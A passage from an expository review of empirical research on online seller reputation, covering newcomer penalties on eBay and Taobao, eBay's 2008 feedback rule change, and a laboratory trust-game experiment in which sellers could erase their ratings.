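The cost of a restart also depends on how long the newcomer penalty lasts. Resnick and colleagues said their experiment could not establish how many sales a seller needs to build a strong reputation. The new accounts in the experiment collected only 5 to 17 positive ratings each. Those ratings did not measurably narrow the gap with the established account, but the estimate is too rough to rule out a fairly quick recovery.

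In Hui and colleagues' model, each seller is either high or low quality, and buyers believe that about 70 percent of new sellers are high quality. Each sale gives the buyer a good or bad experience, and good ones are more common with high-quality sellers. The buyer then revises the estimate of the seller's quality by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The more the experience changes the buyer's mind, the more likely the buyer is to leave a rating, but buyers are much less willing to report bad experiences than good ones. Later buyers take these habits into account, so they learn something even from an unrated sale.

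Hui and colleagues estimated buyers' willingness to rate from the records of eBay sellers who first listed an item in March 2011. They could not determine from these records how often each type of seller satisfies a buyer, because many disappointed buyers leave no feedback. The first version of the study, *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2022), assumed these satisfaction rates. For the later version, Hui and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who shopped online at least once a month.

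| | 2022 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the satisfaction rates | Assumption | Survey |
| Good experiences with a high-quality seller | 95% | 88% |
| Good experiences with a low-quality seller | 80% | 49% |
| Sales needed to reveal the seller's type | About 100 | 25 |
| Ratings received by then | 65 to 70 | About 17 |

The estimate fell because the survey's respondents imagined a much wider gap between high- and low-quality sellers. A bad experience is about four times as likely to come from a low-quality seller in both versions, but in the later one low-quality sellers disappoint half their buyers instead of a fifth, so the evidence against them builds up faster. Good experiences also reveal more in the later version, where they are 1.8 times as likely with a high-quality seller as with a low-quality one, compared with 1.2 times in the first. If every experience became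 public, an average sale would provide about three and a half times as much evidence under the survey's figures, which accounts for most of the fourfold difference. The two versions may also have used different standards. The later one's figure of 25 is the point at which 95 percent of simulated sellers are classified correctly, and Hui and colleagues say that buyers "essentially know" a seller's type only after 50.

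The shorter time is not necessarily the better estimate, because the survey recorded what shoppers believed, not how sellers performed. Cabral and Hortaçsu's estimates for good and bad sellers were only 0.3 percentage points apart, and with a gap that small, gathering the same amount of evidence would take something like 10,000 sales. Their figures probably understate the gap, because they came from ratings, which leave out unhappy buyers who said nothing. Both of Hui and colleagues' estimates also assume that buyers know a seller's entire history, including unrated sales. Real buyers, who see a score and a percentage, will learn more slowly.

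The difference between 25 and 100 sales matters because most new sellers sell little. Sellers who started in March 2011 averaged 24 sales in their first year, and only the top 5 percent made 86 or more. If 25 sales are enough, buyers can judge a typical active newcomer within about a year. If they need 100, most accounts never reach that point, and a bad seller could leave eBay before buyers have enough sales to judge by.

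By the survey's numbers, a buyer dealing with a new account should expect a good experience about 76 percent of the time, since roughly seven in ten new sellers are of high quality. The figure is 88 percent for a seller known to be good and 49 percent for one known to be bad. Starting again therefore lowers buyers' expectations of a good seller by 12 points and raises their expectations of an exposed bad seller by 27. Hui and colleagues did not model sellers who return under new names, but buyers who treat a stranger as an average new seller do not penalize newcomers enough to deter exposed sellers from trying again. If buyers learned a seller's quality faster, honest newcomers would have lower earnings for less time, and returning bad sellers would be recognized sooner.

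Hui and colleagues' 2022 version also measured what the wait costs. They followed new sellers who made at least 338 sales in their first year, the top 1 percent, and compared each seller's early and later fixed-price sales of identical new goods. Prices were about 7 percent lower for the first sales than after 156 ratings, which is close to the postcard result. The chance that a listing sold rose steeply with the first ratings and then leveled off, and Hui and colleagues concluded that the first 50 or so ratings mattered most. These sellers were unusually successful and may also have become better at writing listings, so ratings may not explain the whole rise.

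### New sellers on Taobao

Lower early prices may also be an investment, as Fan, Ju and Xiao (2016) argue in *Reputation Premium and Reputation Management*, using data from Taobao, China's largest online marketplace. Their data cover a random quarter of all its sellers, more than a million accounts, with monthly records of each seller's revenue, number of sales and survival from March 2010 to April 2011. Buyers scored each sale +1, 0 or −1, with +1 as the default, and Taobao displayed each seller's total score as one of 20 grades. Sellers could therefore raise their grade simply by selling more.

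Fan and colleagues compared each seller with itself over time, adjusting for changes that affected the whole site in a given month. An unobserved change, such as a seller losing interest, could still have affected both ratings and sales. To limit this problem, they also used each seller's purchases as a buyer to predict its rating, assuming that past purchases would not otherwise affect this month's sales.

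They found opposite effects for established and new sellers:

- For an established seller, one more grade increased monthly revenue by about 38 percent. Prices and the number of sales both rose. The chance of still being in business a year later went up by about 9 percentage points, from an average of 79 percent.
- For a new seller, one more grade reduced monthly revenue by about 17 percent. The number of sales rose, but new sellers cut their prices so much that they took in less money, and their chance of surviving fell.

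The new sellers' revenue fell as their grades improved, even though they handled more orders. If they had cared only about this month's profit, their profit should have risen, because a better grade attracts more buyers, and their revenue should have risen even more to cover the cost of filling the extra orders. Fan and colleagues conclude that the new sellers were giving up money to reach the higher grades at which established sellers earned their premium. When they followed one group of new sellers for about a year, the price cuts shrank and revenue grew as the sellers became established.

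A seller who restarted would have to pay for this climb again. The 38 percent gain applies to established sellers, so it does not show the cost of falling to the bottom. But if it held for each grade, an established seller who dropped three grades would lose about 62 percent of monthly revenue, several times the loss that the postcard experiment suggests.

Restarting was also difficult on Taobao. To open a seller's account, a person had to upload a scan of a national identification card and a photograph of themselves holding it. Buyers there had less reason than eBay's to suspect that a new seller was a returning cheat, and Taobao's escrow service protected their payments. New sellers still charged and earned less than established ones, so the newcomer penalty apparently does not depend only on fear of whitewashing. Buyers are also unsure about people who really are new, and some penalty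 would probably remain if every account had a verified identity.

### Lower prices and fewer sales

Evidence from many other markets supports a reputation premium, but its size varies widely. A meta-analysis by Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens (2021) pooled the results of 107 studies of online markets between individuals and found that sellers with better reputations do better on various measures of success. According to Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *The Risk Creates the Reward*, about 41 percent of those studies found that a good reputation had no effect or a negative effect on price, and about 44 percent found that a bad reputation had no effect or a positive effect.

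Many of the null results may come from small samples. If the true premium were 8.1 percent, a repeat of the postcard experiment with another 198 pairs would find a statistically significant effect only about half the time, even by the lenient one-sided test. Some of the variation in the premium is real, however. Jiao's thesis, *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets* (2023), argues that a rating system may work by attracting and keeping honest sellers, after which buyers have less reason to pay extra for a good record. A small premium can therefore be a sign that ratings are working. But it also means that a seller loses little by restarting, so a market that has few cheats because of its ratings may be easy for the next cheat to return to.

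Studies of price can also miss the penalty when it takes the form of fewer sales. A new seller with a fixed-price listing can cut the price to keep selling, or charge as much as an established rival and sell less often. A seller who does the latter loses income, but comparing prices won't show it. Jin and Kato's work on sports trading cards, one of the earlier eBay studies that Resnick and colleagues review, shows this pattern. Positive ratings made a sale more likely, and negative ones made it less likely unless a professional had graded the card, but neither reliably changed the price.

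Auction data can also hide the loss. Resnick and colleagues point out that studies using only completed sales underestimate the effect of reputation, because they leave out unsold lots, and the lots a little-known seller does sell tend to be those that happened to attract a keen bidder.

Starting again can cut a seller's profit by a much larger percentage than it cuts the price. A dealer who sells 100 lots a month at $15 each and spends $10 per lot on stock and postage makes a profit of $500. On a new account that gets the postcard experiment's discount, the price falls to $13.88 and the profit on 100 lots to $388, so losing an 8 percent price premium reduces profit by 22 percent. If the new account also sells only 90 lots, roughly the ratio between the new and old accounts in the experiment, profit falls to about $350, or 30 percent less than before. If it sells 50 lots, the loss is about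 61 percent. The dealer can relist the unsold lots, so some of these sales are only delayed, but the income comes later and relisting takes time.

The experiment probably understates the fall in sales, because Swanson fixed the number of lots each account listed. It measured how often buyers bid on an unknown seller's listings, but did not let the new accounts' trade grow or shrink. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a real newcomer has to sell at low prices for some time to build up trade.

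The number of sales may also explain why so many of Cabral and Hortaçsu's sellers stayed after their first complaint. Their sales usually began to grow again, while a new account starts with almost no sales and has to attract buyers who don't know the seller. Waiting was therefore probably cheaper for an established seller with one complaint, although the drop in sales after a first complaint was much larger than an 8 percent cut in price, and that comparison alone would have favored new accounts for many sellers. Someone with ten ratings and one complaint had much less trade to rebuild.

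## eBay after 2008: did bad sellers leave or behave better?

In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from punishing a complaint with a negative rating for the buyer. This made it safer for buyers to complain and should have made sellers' records more accurate. Bad sellers could then leave, improve or put up with fewer sales. The two main studies of the change disagree about which they did.

### The two rule changes

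In May 2007 eBay added detailed seller ratings, which let buyers give one to five stars for the item description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay showed only each seller's averages over the previous 12 months, and only if the seller had more than ten of these ratings, so that sellers could not work out who had given them a low score. Buyers could leave stars only alongside the old positive, neutral or negative rating, which the seller could still trace. A buyer who was afraid to criticise a seller openly could therefore post a positive rating and give one star for shipping.

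Sellers still retaliated against buyers who left bad ratings. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that electronics sellers responded to 37 percent of negative or neutral ratings with a negative or neutral rating of their own, but did so for only 0.04 percent of positive ones. Mutual dissatisfaction with bad deals doesn't fully explain this, because when the seller rated first and the buyer later complained, the seller's rating had been positive about 92 percent of the time. Buyers had reason to worry about retaliation because many also sold on eBay, and the main listing page combined the ratings a member had earned as a buyer and as a seller.

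In January 2008 eBay announced that sellers could no longer leave negative or neutral ratings for buyers, and the rule took effect in May. eBay also stopped buyers and sellers from agreeing to withdraw the ratings they had given each other. *eBay Tips the Scales* (2014), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, reports that sellers argued they had lost their protection against bidders who did not pay and customers who made unreasonable demands. Some sellers boycotted the site for a week in February.

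### Better service from the sellers who stayed

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2013), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay accounts. In May 2007 they randomly chose 3,000 accounts offering goods in each of five categories: laptops, MP3 players, model trains, trading cards, and food and wine. They downloaded the accounts' public pages 18 times between June 2007 and July 2009.

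Klein and colleagues used the star ratings to measure service. Buyers could already give low stars safely before May 2008, so the new rule gave them no obvious reason to score the same service differently, and a rise in the stars should mean that service had improved. Each published score covered 12 months, so the researchers used the share of a seller's stars that dated from after the change to estimate how the newer stars differed from the older ones. They compared each seller only with itself, so the departure of poor sellers could not raise the result.

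The average star rating rose by 0.058 from 4.71, enough to move a seller from roughly the 40th to the 60th percentile of the earlier scores. Sellers who had been below the median gained 0.090 and those above it 0.032. Scores had been flat during the year before the change, so general grade inflation is an unlikely cause. The number of star ratings per public rating rose from 0.42 to 0.46, which is evidence against the possibility that buyers who had used low stars as a safe way to complain switched to public negatives and stopped leaving stars.

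Klein and colleagues counted a seller as gone after the account's last star rating. Almost 80 percent of the lowest-scoring tenth of sellers on May 1, 2008 had become inactive by June 2009, compared with about 45 percent of the highest-scoring tenth. Both figures are somewhat too high, because occasional sellers look inactive toward the end of the data.

Poor sellers were thus much more likely to leave, but the rule change did not noticeably increase the rate at which they left. Klein and colleagues compared the monthly exit rate in July and August 2008 with the rate in April and May. The later rate was 0.3 percentage points higher for all sellers (standard error 0.2) and 2.5 points lower for the worst tenth (standard error 1.5). Neither difference is statistically significant, and an increase of more than about half a point among the worst tenth is unlikely. Klein and colleagues conclude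 that describing goods honestly and shipping them promptly was a small burden even for poor sellers, compared with what they could earn by staying.

The comparison could miss sellers who left early, because eBay had announced the rule in January and Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan report that its effects began right after the announcement. Sellers who quit in February are not counted in either pair of months, and those who quit in April raise the exit rate that Klein and colleagues compared with the summer's.

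Sellers' scores also slipped before they left. The ratio of a seller's current score to the score three months earlier was about half a percent lower for leavers than for stayers. The gap is small, but each score averages a year of ratings, so the newest ratings must have fallen by more. This fits the complaints that Cabral and Hortaçsu found in sellers' last 25 ratings. Klein and colleagues think that sellers gave worse service because they planned to leave, but cannot rule out that falling scores drove them out.

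### Buyers moved away from poor sellers

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan had records of every electronics sale on eBay from July 2007 to July 2009, including disputes buyers filed with the company. After the change, the share of negative ratings fell by 50 percent, one- and two-star ratings by 19 percent and disputes by 17 percent.

They tested for adverse selection by looking at how much each seller sold. Before the change, each act of retaliation in one six-month period was associated with 18 fewer sales in the next. Afterwards it was associated with more than 70 fewer. The average seller made 30 sales in six months. When they compared each seller only with its own record at other times, past retaliation made no difference to sales before the change but was associated with about 65 fewer afterwards.

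To divide up the improvement, they multiplied the fraction of each seller's transactions that went badly by the seller's market share and added up the results. They then calculated how much the total would have changed if only market shares had changed, and how much if only sellers' service had.

In an example from Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, seller A makes 40 percent of sales and disappoints 10 percent of buyers, while seller B makes 60 percent and disappoints 5 percent, so 7 percent of all sales go badly. After the change, A still disappoints 10 percent of buyers but makes only 20 percent of sales. B makes 80 percent and disappoints just 1 percent, so 2.8 percent of all sales go badly. If only service had changed, the overall figure would have fallen to 4.6 percent. That fall is 57 percent of the improvement, which leaves 43 percent for the shift in trade. If only market shares had changed,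 the figure would have fallen to 6 percent, so the shift in trade would account for 24 percent of the improvement. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan report both estimates, which differ because B's better service matters more once B has more customers.

The table gives the part of the improvement that they attribute to trade moving away from poor sellers, which they count as a reduction in adverse selection:

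| Measure of bad service | Three months before and after | One month before and after | Three months, adjusted for trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low star ratings | 75–77% | 56–77% | 65–81% |
| Negative or neutral ratings | 49–60% | 79–93% | 66–72% |
| Complaints of any kind | 60–70% | 42–54% | 66–85% |

Their main estimate, 49 to 77 percent, comes from the first column. The estimates in the other columns vary a good deal with the method, but the shift in trade accounts for at least two-fifths of the improvement in every version.

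The unadjusted figures are based on the assumption that every seller would have kept the same quality and market share without the new rule. But in Klein and colleagues' data, poor sellers were always quicker to leave, so some of the shift would have happened anyway. The last column is an attempt to allow for this by projecting each seller's quality and sales from the previous year.

eBay also changed something else that could have taken trade from poor sellers. In early 2008 it replaced its old search order, which put auctions closest to ending first, with a ranking called Best Match that took account of sellers' stars. Klein and colleagues found that the worst tenth of sellers then received about 13 percent fewer star ratings a month, and that no other group had a significant loss. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan concede that they cannot rule out other changes within eBay. Part of the shift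 that they credit to honest feedback may therefore be due to search.

### Why the two studies divide the effect differently

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a careless seller's orders fall from 40 a month to 10. Klein and colleagues would count this as a seller who stayed, while Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan would count it as a reduction in adverse selection. The latter argue that people who stop selling professionally on eBay often return to sell a used phone or other personal items, so an account can remain active long after the business has closed.

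They also argue that Klein and colleagues' sample was biased toward survivors, because Klein's team chose the accounts a year before the change. The accounts were indeed nearly four years old on average. Only accounts with more than ten star ratings had a score (4,429 of 14,684 in June 2008), so the test of the worst tenth leaves out the smallest sellers.

However, the choice of sample seems to matter less than the definition. When Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan applied their method to Klein and colleagues' data, they attributed 48 to 58 percent of the improvement to the shift in trade. Even among these older accounts, poor sellers lost trade to better ones without leaving any faster than before.

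Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan have much better evidence that bad sellers lost customers than that they closed their accounts. They counted a seller as gone after either three or six months without a sale. The exit rate rose by 16.5 percent under one definition and 1.6 percent under the other, but their text and table are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which definition. The larger figure is also measured against a downward trend in exits, which in the regression lowers the exit rate each month by about a quarter as much as the rule change raised it. A slightly different trend could therefore give a very different answer.

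### Sellers who had negative ratings withdrawn

Before 2008, a seller who received a negative rating could leave one for the buyer in return, then offer to cancel both. Ye, Gao and Viswanathan (2009), in *The Good, The Bad, or the Ugly?*, studied sellers who had relied on such withdrawals. They found many of them among the members who pledged on eBay's forum to join the February boycott.

Between July 2007 and January 2008, negatives made up 0.21 percent of the ratings of 431 boycotters, compared with 0.31 percent for 3,037 ordinary sellers. But another 0.66 percent of the boycotters' ratings had been withdrawn, compared with 0.13 percent for the ordinary sellers. Ye and colleagues read 100 of the withdrawn ratings and found few cases of a seller putting right a genuine mistake. With withdrawn ratings included, the boycotters' rate of negatives was 0.87 percent, about twice the ordinary sellers'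 0.44 percent.

A year later, when negatives could not be withdrawn, the boycotters' share of negatives was 0.90 percent and the ordinary sellers' was 0.69 percent, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Ye and colleagues also compared 249 "revokers", sellers who had received more than four negatives and had at least 40 percent of them withdrawn, with 2,786 sellers who had never had one withdrawn. The revokers' share of negatives, including withdrawn ones, went from 1.80 to 1.87 percent, while the other sellers' share almost doubled, from 0.26 to 0.50 percent.

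The rise in negative feedback for the other sellers suggests how much more readily buyers complained once they were safe from retaliation. If the revokers' service had stayed the same, their negatives should have risen at least as much, so Ye and colleagues infer that they tried harder. Revokers also cut back on second-chance offers, which let a losing bidder buy the item and can make buyers suspicious. These offers fell from 1.64 to 0.97 percent of revokers' listings, and from 1.04 to 0.83 percent for the other sellers. Ye and colleagues conclude that the revokers could have provided good service earlier but chose not to.

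That conclusion is too generous. After the ban, the revokers still received nearly four times as many negative ratings as the other sellers. Ye and colleagues had also selected them because they had a bad half-year, which was presumably due in part to bad luck that would not have lasted.

A more serious problem is that Ye and colleagues kept only sellers with ratings both before and after the change, so anyone who left is missing. This removed 26 percent of the boycotters originally identified, but only 7 percent of the ordinary sellers. Some of the missing boycotters may have had no ratings in the earlier period. Others had probably left eBay, since Ye and colleagues report that many sellers moved to rival auction sites. As a group, the remaining boycotters may have behaved better partly because the worst had left.

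### Dissatisfied buyers who rate nobody

Many unhappy buyers still left no negative rating after the new rule made complaining safer. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, examined more than 44 million eBay sales from October 2011, over three years after retaliation ended. Buyers had left a negative rating on 0.39 percent of the sales and opened a dispute over more than 1 percent, although a dispute takes much more effort than a rating. Over 3.3 percent of buyers' messages after a sale contained language that suggested a bad experience.

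About 35 percent of buyers left no rating, and Nosko and Tadelis suspected that many of them were disappointed. Negative ratings still identified the buyer, and some sellers harassed buyers to get them changed. The percentage of positive ratings shown beside a seller's name ignored buyers who left no rating, and it was so high for almost everyone that a seller with 98 percent was in the bottom tenth.

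Nosko and Tadelis divided each seller's positive ratings by the seller's total number of sales. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, so eBay shows both as 99 percent positive. If one made 120 sales and the other 150, they score 82.5 and 66 percent on the new measure. Buyers could not calculate this score because eBay did not display total sales. The average score across sellers was 64 percent, and people who bought from higher-scoring sellers were less likely to open a dispute, leave a negative rating or give low stars.

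Nosko and Tadelis then followed 935,326 people who had opened accounts in 2011 and bought something within 30 days. Those who bought from a seller in the top quarter on the new measure were about 4 percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than those who bought from one in the bottom quarter. The effect on whether they returned to the same seller was about half as large. When a careless seller disappoints a customer, other sellers on eBay therefore lose some of that customer's future purchases too.

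This weakens the link between bad service and seller exit. A buyer who gives up on eBay without rating anyone leaves the seller's record unchanged, so the next buyer sees no warning. In the inequality for cheating and restarting, *V(old)* stays high, and the seller has no reason to leave or open a new account. New buyers are especially likely to leave this way, since a seller's quality had the strongest effect on whether buyers returned during their first few purchases, and very little effect after a thousand.

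Nosko and Tadelis also tested whether eBay could use their measure without showing it to anyone. From December 14, 2011 to January 2, 2012, eBay placed 10 percent of its American traffic in a group whose search results ranked sellers with higher scores further up. After leaving out people who had used more than one browser, Nosko and Tadelis compared about 1.26 million users in this group with 11.5 million who saw the usual results:

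| | Usual search results | Higher-scoring sellers promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the sellers people bought from | 61.57% | 62.27% |
| Share of users who bought again within 180 days | 61.55% | 61.85% |

Visits were equally likely to end in a purchase in both groups, so the new order did not seem to make goods harder to find. The gain in returning buyers was tiny, and it fell from 0.3 to 0.1 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the two groups' past purchases. That is still about 1,300 extra returning customers. The gain was in proportion to the change in seller quality, since the experiment raised the quality of the sellers people bought from by less than one point. The quarter of users with the fewest past purchases gained about 0.25 points, close to the overall figure. The quarter with the most past purchases gained only 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, as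 expected if experienced buyers had already made up their minds about the site.

Lower search placement reduces a bad seller's sales even when nobody complains publicly. It could also give the seller a reason to open a new account, if an account with no score ranked higher. Nosko and Tadelis measured only how buyers responded, so their experiment does not show whether any demoted sellers left.

### Exits without a forwarding address

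Neither main study can show whether sellers who left came back under new accounts. Klein and colleagues followed a fixed list of accounts and say they could not study entry. They tried to trace members who changed their user names, but eBay removed an account's feedback page when the account closed. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan had far more complete records, but they define exit by account and do not describe any attempt to match departed sellers with new accounts.

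Sellers who return under new accounts could distort how Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan divide the improvement between bad sellers leaving and sellers behaving better. If a seller dropped a damaged account and carried on under a new one, the old account's sales would fall to zero, as if a bad seller had left, and any better service on the new account would seem to come from a different person. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan report that the smallest sellers, with fewer than 12 sales in the past year, received more negative ratings for some months after the change and began to recover after about six months. They suggest that poor small sellers had left and better ones had replaced them, but some of the replacements could have been the same people.

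Klein and colleagues found no noticeable rise in exits among established sellers, even the worst-rated tenth, which limits how much whitewashing the change could have caused in that group. More accurate feedback lowers the value of a poor seller's old account, but it also lowers the value of a new account, *V(new)*, for a seller who plans to keep giving poor service, because buyers can rate the new account just as freely. A seller who is willing to improve has less need of a new account, because old ratings dropped out of the published stars after 12 months.

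Small sellers had less to lose by starting again, and Ye and colleagues note that sellers could fairly easily create a new account even after eBay had closed their old one. But Klein and colleagues could not rank sellers with only a few ratings, because those sellers had no published star score, and Ye and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than 500 ratings.

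## A laboratory market in which sellers could erase their ratings

In a laboratory market, the researcher knows which new accounts belong to people who have traded before. Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, used this to measure re-entry directly. He ran two kinds of market at the University of Bonn, identical except that sellers in one could erase their ratings and start again as new sellers. Because he decided which markets had this option, any difference between them beyond chance must come from it.

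### The trust game and the ratings

In the trust game, a buyer and a seller each start a round with 10 points. The buyer sends the seller between 0 and 10 of them, and the experimenter triples the amount. The seller then decides how much to give back, if anything. If the buyer sends all 10, the seller has 40 points and can split them evenly or keep them all, leaving the buyer with nothing.

The amount sent measures the buyer's trust. Wibral measures the seller's trustworthiness by the buyer's return, which is the amount given back divided by the amount sent, minus one. The return is −100 percent if the seller keeps everything. It is 100 percent if the seller gives back twice the amount sent, which always leaves the two with equal totals.

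Each session had 12 students, six buyers and six sellers, who kept their roles for 20 rounds. A computer paired them at random and never matched the same two people twice in a row. After each trade the buyer had to rate the seller as positive, neutral or negative, and sellers could not rate buyers. The next buyer saw the seller's latest rating and the total number of each type of rating before deciding how much to send.

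In the markets with erasable ratings, sellers could look at their own record at the start of each round and delete it at no cost. The buyer then saw only the label "new player". Wibral made that label ambiguous by adding some players who really were new. Three buyers and three sellers played from the start, and one more buyer and one more seller joined in each of rounds 4, 8 and 13, after doing a paid letter-counting task while they waited. Everyone knew that new players would join, but not when or how many.

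Wibral also ran a control market with no ratings at all. Each of the three markets had eight sessions, with 288 students in total.

### Less trust, and buyers bore the loss

| | No ratings | Erasable ratings | Permanent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 5.16 | 6.00 | 7.04 |
| Buyers' average return | 16% | 36% | 61% |
| Buyer's earnings per round | 11.07 | 12.33 | 14.49 |
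| Seller's earnings per round | 19.25 | 19.67 | 19.58 |

When sellers could erase their ratings, buyers sent less and sellers gave back a smaller share. Buyers sent nothing in 15 percent of rounds, compared with 8 percent when ratings were permanent. Sellers who received something kept all of it 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent. Each point sent adds two to the pair's combined total, so the loss of trust reduced each pair's earnings by about two points per round. Buyers bore all of that loss, and sellers as a group earned about the same in both markets.

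Sellers might simply have been less generous to buyers who sent less. Wibral checked this by applying the returns sellers gave in the permanent market to the amounts buyers sent in the erasable one. Buyers would then have earned 56 percent, instead of the 36 percent they actually got.

The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because players in a session influence one another and there were only eight sessions of each kind. If erasure made no difference, gaps between session averages at least this large would occur by chance 9 percent of the time for the amount sent and 6 percent of the time for the return. A regression on individual rounds gives 2 percent for the return. Results also varied more between sessions when ratings could be erased. Buyers' average return ranged from −6 to 81 percent in those sessions, compared with 47 to 81 percent in sessions with permanent ratings. Three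 of the erasable sessions were at 11 percent or below, but four were at 46 percent or above, so some groups of students stayed about as honest as those who could not erase their ratings.

### When sellers erased their records

Sellers erased their ratings in 28.4 percent of the rounds in which they could, or about once every three and a half rounds. That is roughly 209 erasures by 48 sellers. They usually did so when it paid. Wibral scored each record by subtracting negative ratings from positive ones and compared what buyers sent:

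| What the buyer saw | Average amount sent |
|---|---|
| One more positive than negative | 6.79 |
| As many positives as negatives | 4.89 |
| "New player" | 4.88 |
| One more negative than positive | 3.29 |

A seller whose score had fallen to −1 could expect about 1.6 points more from the next buyer by erasing the record. Sellers with that score erased it 86 percent of the time, and these cases made up 63 percent of all erasures. Another 25 percent came at a score of zero, where erasing brought no gain on average. But buyers sent substantially more to sellers whose latest rating was positive, so a seller who reached zero through a positive rating followed by a negative one may have received less than the average for that score. Wibral suggests that some sellers earned a positive rating by sharing fairly, kept the money in the next round, and erased the record after getting a negative rating.

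The histories of individual accounts fit that explanation. Accounts that lasted several rounds gave buyers positive returns early on and a loss in the final round. This resembles the run of complaints that Cabral and Hortaçsu found at the end of eBay accounts, but neither pattern is clear evidence of planning. Sellers erased their records mostly after bad ratings, so the last round before an erasure would tend to be a bad one even if the seller cheated on impulse.

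Roughly, one group of sellers erased their ratings at most once and treated buyers well, while the other erased often and gave little back. The second group earned more. Sellers who received more negative than positive ratings over the session earned 20.74 points per round, compared with 18.39 for those who received more positive ratings. When ratings were permanent, sellers with mostly negative ratings earned 19.75 and those with mostly positive ratings earned 19.22, a difference that could easily be chance.

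The opportunists could have made even more. A seller who kept everything in every round and always appeared as a new player would have earned about 24.6 points per round (10 plus three times 4.88), if buyers had kept sending new players 4.88 points. Buyers would have had to send new players no more than about 2.8 points to bring this down to the 18.39 that well-rated sellers earned. In Friedman and Resnick's theory, players treat newcomers badly enough that nobody gains by restarting. The students penalized newcomers, but much too little to remove that gain.

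### The cost to honest newcomers

After the first round, about 90 percent of the sellers labeled "new player" had erased a record, and the other 10 percent had just joined. Buyers lost an average of 10 percent with sellers who had erased a record and gained an average of 40 percent with genuine newcomers. The figure for newcomers is based on few decisions, since only 24 sellers joined late across the eight sessions.

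Buyers couldn't tell the two groups apart, and on average they lost money on new players, while they earned a 52 percent return from sellers with a record. A buyer who cared only about money would have sent a new player nothing. Buyers sent 4.88 points, a third less than the 7.38 they sent to new players in the permanent market. This reduced the earnings of both groups, including the honest one. A seller who gives buyers a 40 percent return keeps 1.6 points for each point received, so receiving 2.5 fewer points lowers that seller's earnings for the round by 4 points, from about 22 in the permanent market.

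The penalty for being new probably didn't last long for an honest seller, since one positive rating raised the average amount sent to 6.79. But a cheat could earn the trust of later buyers just as quickly. On eBay, however, Hui and colleagues found that new sellers' first 50 or so ratings mattered most.

### Better than no ratings at all?

Buyers in the erasable market still made a profit, with an average return of 36 percent, compared with 16 percent in the control market. From this comparison, Wibral argues that ratings probably make sellers more trustworthy than no ratings would, even when sellers can erase them. On session averages, a gap that large would arise by chance 14 percent of the time. Two regressions put the figure at 9 and 5 percent. Wibral calls the evidence "at least suggestive".

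There is no good evidence that buyers were more trusting when sellers could erase their ratings. Buyers in that market sent 6.00 points on average, compared with 5.16 in the control market, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance 43 percent of the time if erasing ratings had no effect. Much of the difference comes from a single control session in which trade nearly collapsed and buyers sent only 1.24 points on average. Without that session, the control average would be about 5.7.

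Some of the 36 percent return came from sellers who would have been fair even without ratings. In the last round, sellers had no further trades to protect, yet 11 of the 34 who received something gave the buyer a return of at least 50 percent. Buyers also made a small profit when there were no ratings. Ratings helped buyers find fair sellers, because those sellers had reason to keep a good record and buyers sent more to sellers who had one.

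Wibral repeated the comparison of permanent and erasable records with a simpler game and 48 new students in each market. The buyer chose whether to buy, and the seller chose whether to ship. Both earned 35 if there was no sale and 50 if the seller shipped. If the seller kept the goods, the buyer got nothing and the seller got 70. Buyers saw the seller's actual choices from earlier rounds instead of ratings.

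| | Erasable history | Permanent history |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who bought | 67% | 81% |
| Buyers who bought from a new seller | 52% | 96% |
| Sellers who shipped after a purchase | 69% | 88% |

Erasure did similar harm in this game and the trust game, but here buyers no longer made a profit. Buyers break even in this game if sellers ship 70 percent of the time, so at 69 percent they did no better than if they had refused every sale. In the trust game a seller could satisfy a buyer with a modest return, but here every disappointed buyer lost everything. Wibral did not run this game without any history, so the experiment cannot show whether an erasable history was better than none.

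### How far the result carries

The stakes were small. Ten points were worth 35 cents, students earned €12.35 on average for an hour, and the opportunists' advantage over well-rated sellers came to about 8 cents a round. Students may find it easy to be fair when it costs them so little. People who make a living from fraud would presumably give back less, but buyers with more to lose would also be more careful, so it is hard to say in which direction larger stakes would change the results.

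The rate of erasure can't be used to estimate how often sellers whitewash on real marketplaces. Everyone in the experiment read about the option in the instructions, and sellers saw it on screen before every round and could use it for free. An eBay seller has to think of it, register again, rebuild the listings and give up any regular customers. In the laboratory market with erasable ratings, 37 percent of ratings were also negative, compared with less than 1 percent on eBay. Every buyer who traded had to leave a rating and none had to fear retaliation, so sellers had more bad records to erase.

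Everyone also knew that the game would end after round 20, which limited the value of a good record. Wibral's regressions imply that in the last round buyers' average return dropped to about 17 percent with permanent ratings and to a loss of about 23 percent with erasable ones. A seller who expects years of trade has more to gain from a good record and would probably erase ratings less often.

Unlike in real marketplaces, buyers also could not choose whom to trade with. The computer assigned a buyer to every seller in every round, including sellers who had just erased their records. Buyers could choose to send such a seller no points, but they could not send them to a better seller instead. On eBay or Taobao, sellers who restart also lose sales, which would make whitewashing less attractive than it was in the laboratory.

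Newcomers also could not attract a first buyer by offering a discount or accepting payment after delivery. Such offers might help honest newcomers build a record sooner, but cheats can make them too, and a discount costs little to a seller who doesn't plan to send the goods.

### A market with prices

An earlier experiment did let sellers set prices. Yamagishi and Matsuda (2003), in *The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups*, had Japanese students make and sell imaginary goods to one another. Sellers set each item's quality by spending between 10 and 100 yen on it, and could then advertise any quality and ask any price. The item was worth one and a half times its true quality to the buyer, who learned that quality only after paying. Buyers then rated the seller.

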